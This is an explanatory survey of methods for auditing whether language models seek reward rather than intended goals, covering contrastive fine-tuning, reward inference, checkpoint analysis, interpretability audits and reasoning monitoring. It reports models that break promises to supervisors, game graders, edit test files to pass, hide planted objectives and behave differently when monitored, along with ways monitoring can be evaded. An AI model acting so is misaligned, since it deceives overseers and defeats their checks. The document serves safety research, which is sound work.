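Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may treat the statement as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that. The researchers instead fine-tuned models on about 9,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and training manuals, that described the grader's preference. The documents never showed an AI system acting on this information, because a model might then have imitated that behavior.

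Changing a single belief gives an ambiguous result. Suppose a model reads that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, to ordinary loops. If it starts writing comprehensions, its goal may be to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers ran into this problem in early experiments. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and switched to comprehensions.

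They therefore put two authorities in conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, while the other copy learns the reverse. The measure is

(rate of comprehensions in the first copy) − (rate of comprehensions in the second copy).

A model scores 100 percentage points if it always follows the grader, −100 if it always follows users, and about 0 if it ignores both.

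The most striking results concern honesty. An agent must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds that it can complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. One copy of the model has learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other has learned the reverse. The researchers tested two checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

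| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to break it. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. An observer who saw only the copy that had learned this would have found it honest 91% of the time, even though it had also learned that the leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model was pressured to falsify regulatory reports, had similar results.

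The researchers also measured neutral coding-style choices at four points in the same run. Averaged over 14 kinds of coding task, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, against the leadership and against EU law, which served as a control. The results changed much less when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents. The shift toward the grader was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

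### Checking the method on models with known targets

To test the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. For example, the version trained to please the grader favoured it over users by 81 points. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

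The researchers think this version had not fully learned its target, partly because gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader before the extra training. The training did move it towards users. If they are right, the method may have measured this model correctly, but the model can't be used to validate the method, because validation requires a model with a known target.

A more independent check used models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood had trained them on coding tasks, where they learned to cheat by editing the files that tested their code. After this training, gpt-oss-120b's average shift in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points, measured for comprehensions and loops on short Python tasks. For Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. This fits Redwood's earlier impression that the training affected gpt-oss-120b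 more strongly. The documents never mentioned the kind of cheating the models had learned, so the increase suggests that the models had acquired a broader tendency to favour the grader, not just this way of cheating.

### What contrastive beliefs leave open

The method cannot distinguish a model whose final goal is reward from one that seeks reward as a means to something else, such as a schemer that pleases its grader to avoid being modified. Both act on their beliefs about the grader while it is watching. Their behaviour should differ once the grader can no longer affect anything the schemer cares about, because the schemer then has no reason to keep pleasing it.

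A result near zero is hard to interpret. The model's goals may not involve the grader, the model may not have recalled the documents during the task, or the documents may have described the grader in a way that didn't match the model's concept of it. The researchers revised their documents and training recipe many times before the results became reliable, so a null result with a new model could come from the setup rather than the model's goals. They also compared only a few authorities, and a model might give more weight to one they left out, such as OpenAI's written specification of how its models should behave.

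The conclusions also depend on the documents changing only the intended beliefs. Fine-tuning produces a new model, but the conclusions are meant to apply to the original, and the researchers did not broadly compare the two on unrelated tasks. Most of their tasks were short programming problems, and their evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run. More capable models might also notice a planted belief and hide their usual behaviour.

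### Inferring a reward from a model's outputs

Inverse reinforcement learning can work from a model's ordinary outputs, with no planted beliefs. Many rewards fit those outputs, so *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) calculates a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single best guess.

The researchers give the same prompts to a model before and after training, and treat the trained model's answer as the preferred one in each pair. A fixed encoder turns each answer into numerical features, and they assume the reward is a weighted sum of these features. The probability of preferring one answer to the other depends on the difference in their rewards, in the same way as in the standard model of human judges. The initial prior for each weight is centred on zero. They then update the distribution over the weights in five rounds, using the result of each round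 as the prior for the next.

They tried this on models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. In the main experiment, they had trained the models to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew the true reward. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, the distribution narrowed in every round. They then retrained the original model on the average inferred reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to produce incoherent fragments that avoided toxic words. Toxicity fell about as much with the rewards from later rounds as it did with the true reward.

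An auditor can also use the distribution to see where not to trust the inferred reward, because the uncertainty about a text's reward rose with the text's distance from the training data (correlation 0.989). Few other methods for inferring a model's objective show where their results are unreliable.

But the distribution can narrow even when the data don't determine the goal. Suppose one feature records whether an answer recommends something cheap, another records whether it recommends something American, and the two always change together. Then, as with the drives for happiness and energy, the data determine only the sum of the two features' weights. If each weight has a prior variance of 1, their difference has a variance of 2, which should stay the same however much data the auditor collects.

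Bou and colleagues use a common approximation that treats the weights as independent. If the data supply 99 times as much information about each weight as the prior does, this approximation gives each weight a variance of about 0.01, and the difference between the weights for cheapness and American origin a variance of about 0.02. The reported uncertainty about that difference falls a hundredfold, even though the data don't show whether the model prefers cheap things or American ones. An auditor would have to check separately which combinations of features vary in the data.

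Retraining a model on the inferred reward is a better check because it can expose a reward that goes wrong when a model optimises it, as it did with the flawed reward from the first round. But if the new model is tested only on prompts like the original ones, two rewards that agree on those prompts will both pass.

### Inferring objectives from training checkpoints

Developers usually save many checkpoints during training. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) uses these checkpoints to describe what a reward encourages. A language model compares how successive checkpoints answer the same prompts and proposes objectives in plain words, such as giving longer answers. The method keeps the objective that explains the most reward, then looks for another to explain what is left, focusing on the prompts where the error is largest. It rejects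 an objective if other language models can't use its description to score answers consistently, or if the scores don't follow a regular trend across the checkpoints.

The researchers tested the resulting lists by using them as rewards to train new models. The new models consistently earned more than 90% of the true reward that the original models earned. In a separate study, people compared responses from several models with one from the original. They picked the model trained on the discovered objectives as the most similar 35.6% of the time, a modest advantage over the next best method (27.1%) and the untrained model (20.6%).

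The method can also find incentives that nobody intended. In one trial with a reward model designed to promote helpfulness, the list included more specific practical advice (weight 0.35), longer answers (0.27) and greater permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts (0.08). Over 34 trials, the method found a misaligned objective 58.8% of the time, the highest rate of the methods tested. A version that could only choose from 15 objectives written in advance did so 44.1% of the time, and asking a language model to propose objectives from a random sample never did. An auditor who ran the method once would still have had about a 40% chance of missing the problem. These rates also depend on a language model's judgement of which objectives are misaligned.

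Using many checkpoints seems to help. In a small comparison, the full method found critical misaligned behaviour in three of four trials, while a version using only the first and last checkpoints found it in one.

Chen and colleagues fit their objectives to the training reward, so an auditor needs access to both that reward and the checkpoints. Fitting to the reward also limits what the list of objectives can show about the finished model. In CoinRun's training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" would explain the reward equally well. A model that had every listed objective as a goal in itself could also produce the same list as a model whose only goal was reward. The method is therefore better at finding flaws in the reward than at finding wrong lessons a model learned from a good reward.

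### Looking inside the model

According to Santos-Grueiro, internal evidence could distinguish models that no behavioural test can, if they compute the same answers in different ways. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tried this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) on a model with a goal they had planted. They trained it on documents about the quirks of reward models, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these quirks and hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited quirks from the documents that it had not been trained to exploit.

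Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three found it, using tools for interpreting the network, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only query the model, did not. This suggests that access to the parameters and training data matters a great deal, although four teams is a small sample. The hidden objective had left clear traces in the training data, so a goal that arose by accident, from examples that never mention it, might be much harder to find.

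*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites two findings by Anthropic about the internal activity of models that nobody had given a hidden goal. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads this activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The second finding is stronger because it shows that the representation affected the model's behaviour. It still doesn't establish a goal, since a model could use information about a grader to work out what its task is.

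Internal explanations can be ambiguous in much the same way as behaviour. In this field, an explanation consists of an algorithm and the part of the network that carries it out. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of identification to such explanations. The researchers trained very small networks on logical functions such as "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this function, such as checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or checking separately for 1 followed by 0 and 0 followed by 1.

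In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, the researchers could check every candidate explanation of the kinds they considered. They found that

- many different parts of the network could reproduce its output perfectly,
- the neurons in any one of those parts had several consistent interpretations,
- two different algorithms both got a perfect score on a standard causal test, and
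- each algorithm fitted more than one place in the network.

In the causal test, the experimenter replaces some of the network's internal activity with activity from a different input, then checks whether the output changes as it would if the network were using the proposed algorithm. Even this demanding test did not establish which algorithm the network used.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. A large network has far more places to find an algorithm, but its behaviour is also much richer, which may rule out more candidates. "Exclusive or" has only four inputs, and all the explanations agree on all of them. Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic view that an explanation need only predict a network's behaviour or help people control it. For a developer worried about a learned goal, several explanations are acceptable if they all predict the same behaviour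 in new situations. But if one says the model pursues the intended goal and another says it watches for graders, the developer needs to know which is right.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text sometimes reveals a motive directly. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about their graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts. But they aimed their final action at the grader in 39% to 42%, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have missed some of these cases.

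This kind of evidence is getting weaker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, reported in December 2026 that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*). The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

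One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested earlier. A model that can do this may also be able to work out, without writing anything down, what a grader will reward.

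Recent models are also better at leaving a particular subject out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI gives no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use, so the finding only concerns what models can do. The institute also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored, which is the kind of dependence that Santos-Grueiro's theorem assumes.

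These changes make clean reasoning weaker evidence that a model has the intended goal. Suppose a model with the intended goal never mentions its grader, while a reward-seeker mentions it in 90% of transcripts. A transcript that doesn't mention the grader is then ten times as probable from a model with the intended goal as from a reward-seeker. If reward-seekers mention the grader in only 30% of transcripts, that ratio falls to 1/0.7, or about 1.4. A transcript in which a model plans to deceive its grader is strong evidence against the intended goal in either case.

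### Which goals each test can separate

| Test | Main assumptions | Can separate | Cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behavioural tests | The model acts the same way when nobody is testing it | Goals that recommend different actions in the tests | The intended goal and reward-seeking, if the grader is right |
| Contrastive beliefs | The documents change only the intended beliefs, and the model recalls them | Following the grader and following users or developers | Wanting reward for itself and wanting it as a means |
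| Reward inference from outputs | The reward is a weighted sum of known features | Goals that rank the collected answers differently | Goals whose features always vary together |
| Objective inference from checkpoints | The auditor has the training reward, and people can describe its parts in words | Intended and unintended incentives in the reward | Valuing the rewarded behaviour and valuing the reward |
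| Internal audits | The goal leaves traces that investigators can find and interpret | Goals that involve different internal computations | Goals whose internal explanations fit equally well |
| Written reasoning | The model writes down its motives and does not censor them | A stated motive and its alternatives | Motives that the model leaves out |

Using several tests helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a behavioural test and an internal audit each have a 20% chance of missing a reward-seeker. If those chances are independent, both miss it only 4% of the time. But two behavioural tests may both miss it because the model recognises that it is being tested, and then the chance that both miss it could be as high as 20%. Contrastive beliefs and reward inference both rely on behaviour, so a model that recognises tests could mislead both. An internal audit doesn't depend on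 behaviour in the same way, but the clearest success so far involved a goal that researchers had planted.

The right test also depends on what the developer needs to decide. Learning that a model's honesty depends on what the grader rewards may be enough to decide whether its good scores on an honesty test mean that it values honesty. A developer who needs to know what the model would do once no grader had any power over it would also have to distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from a schemer. Contrastive beliefs about what a grader prefers cannot distinguish the two, and neither can the two methods for inferring objectives if both models have produced the same outputs.
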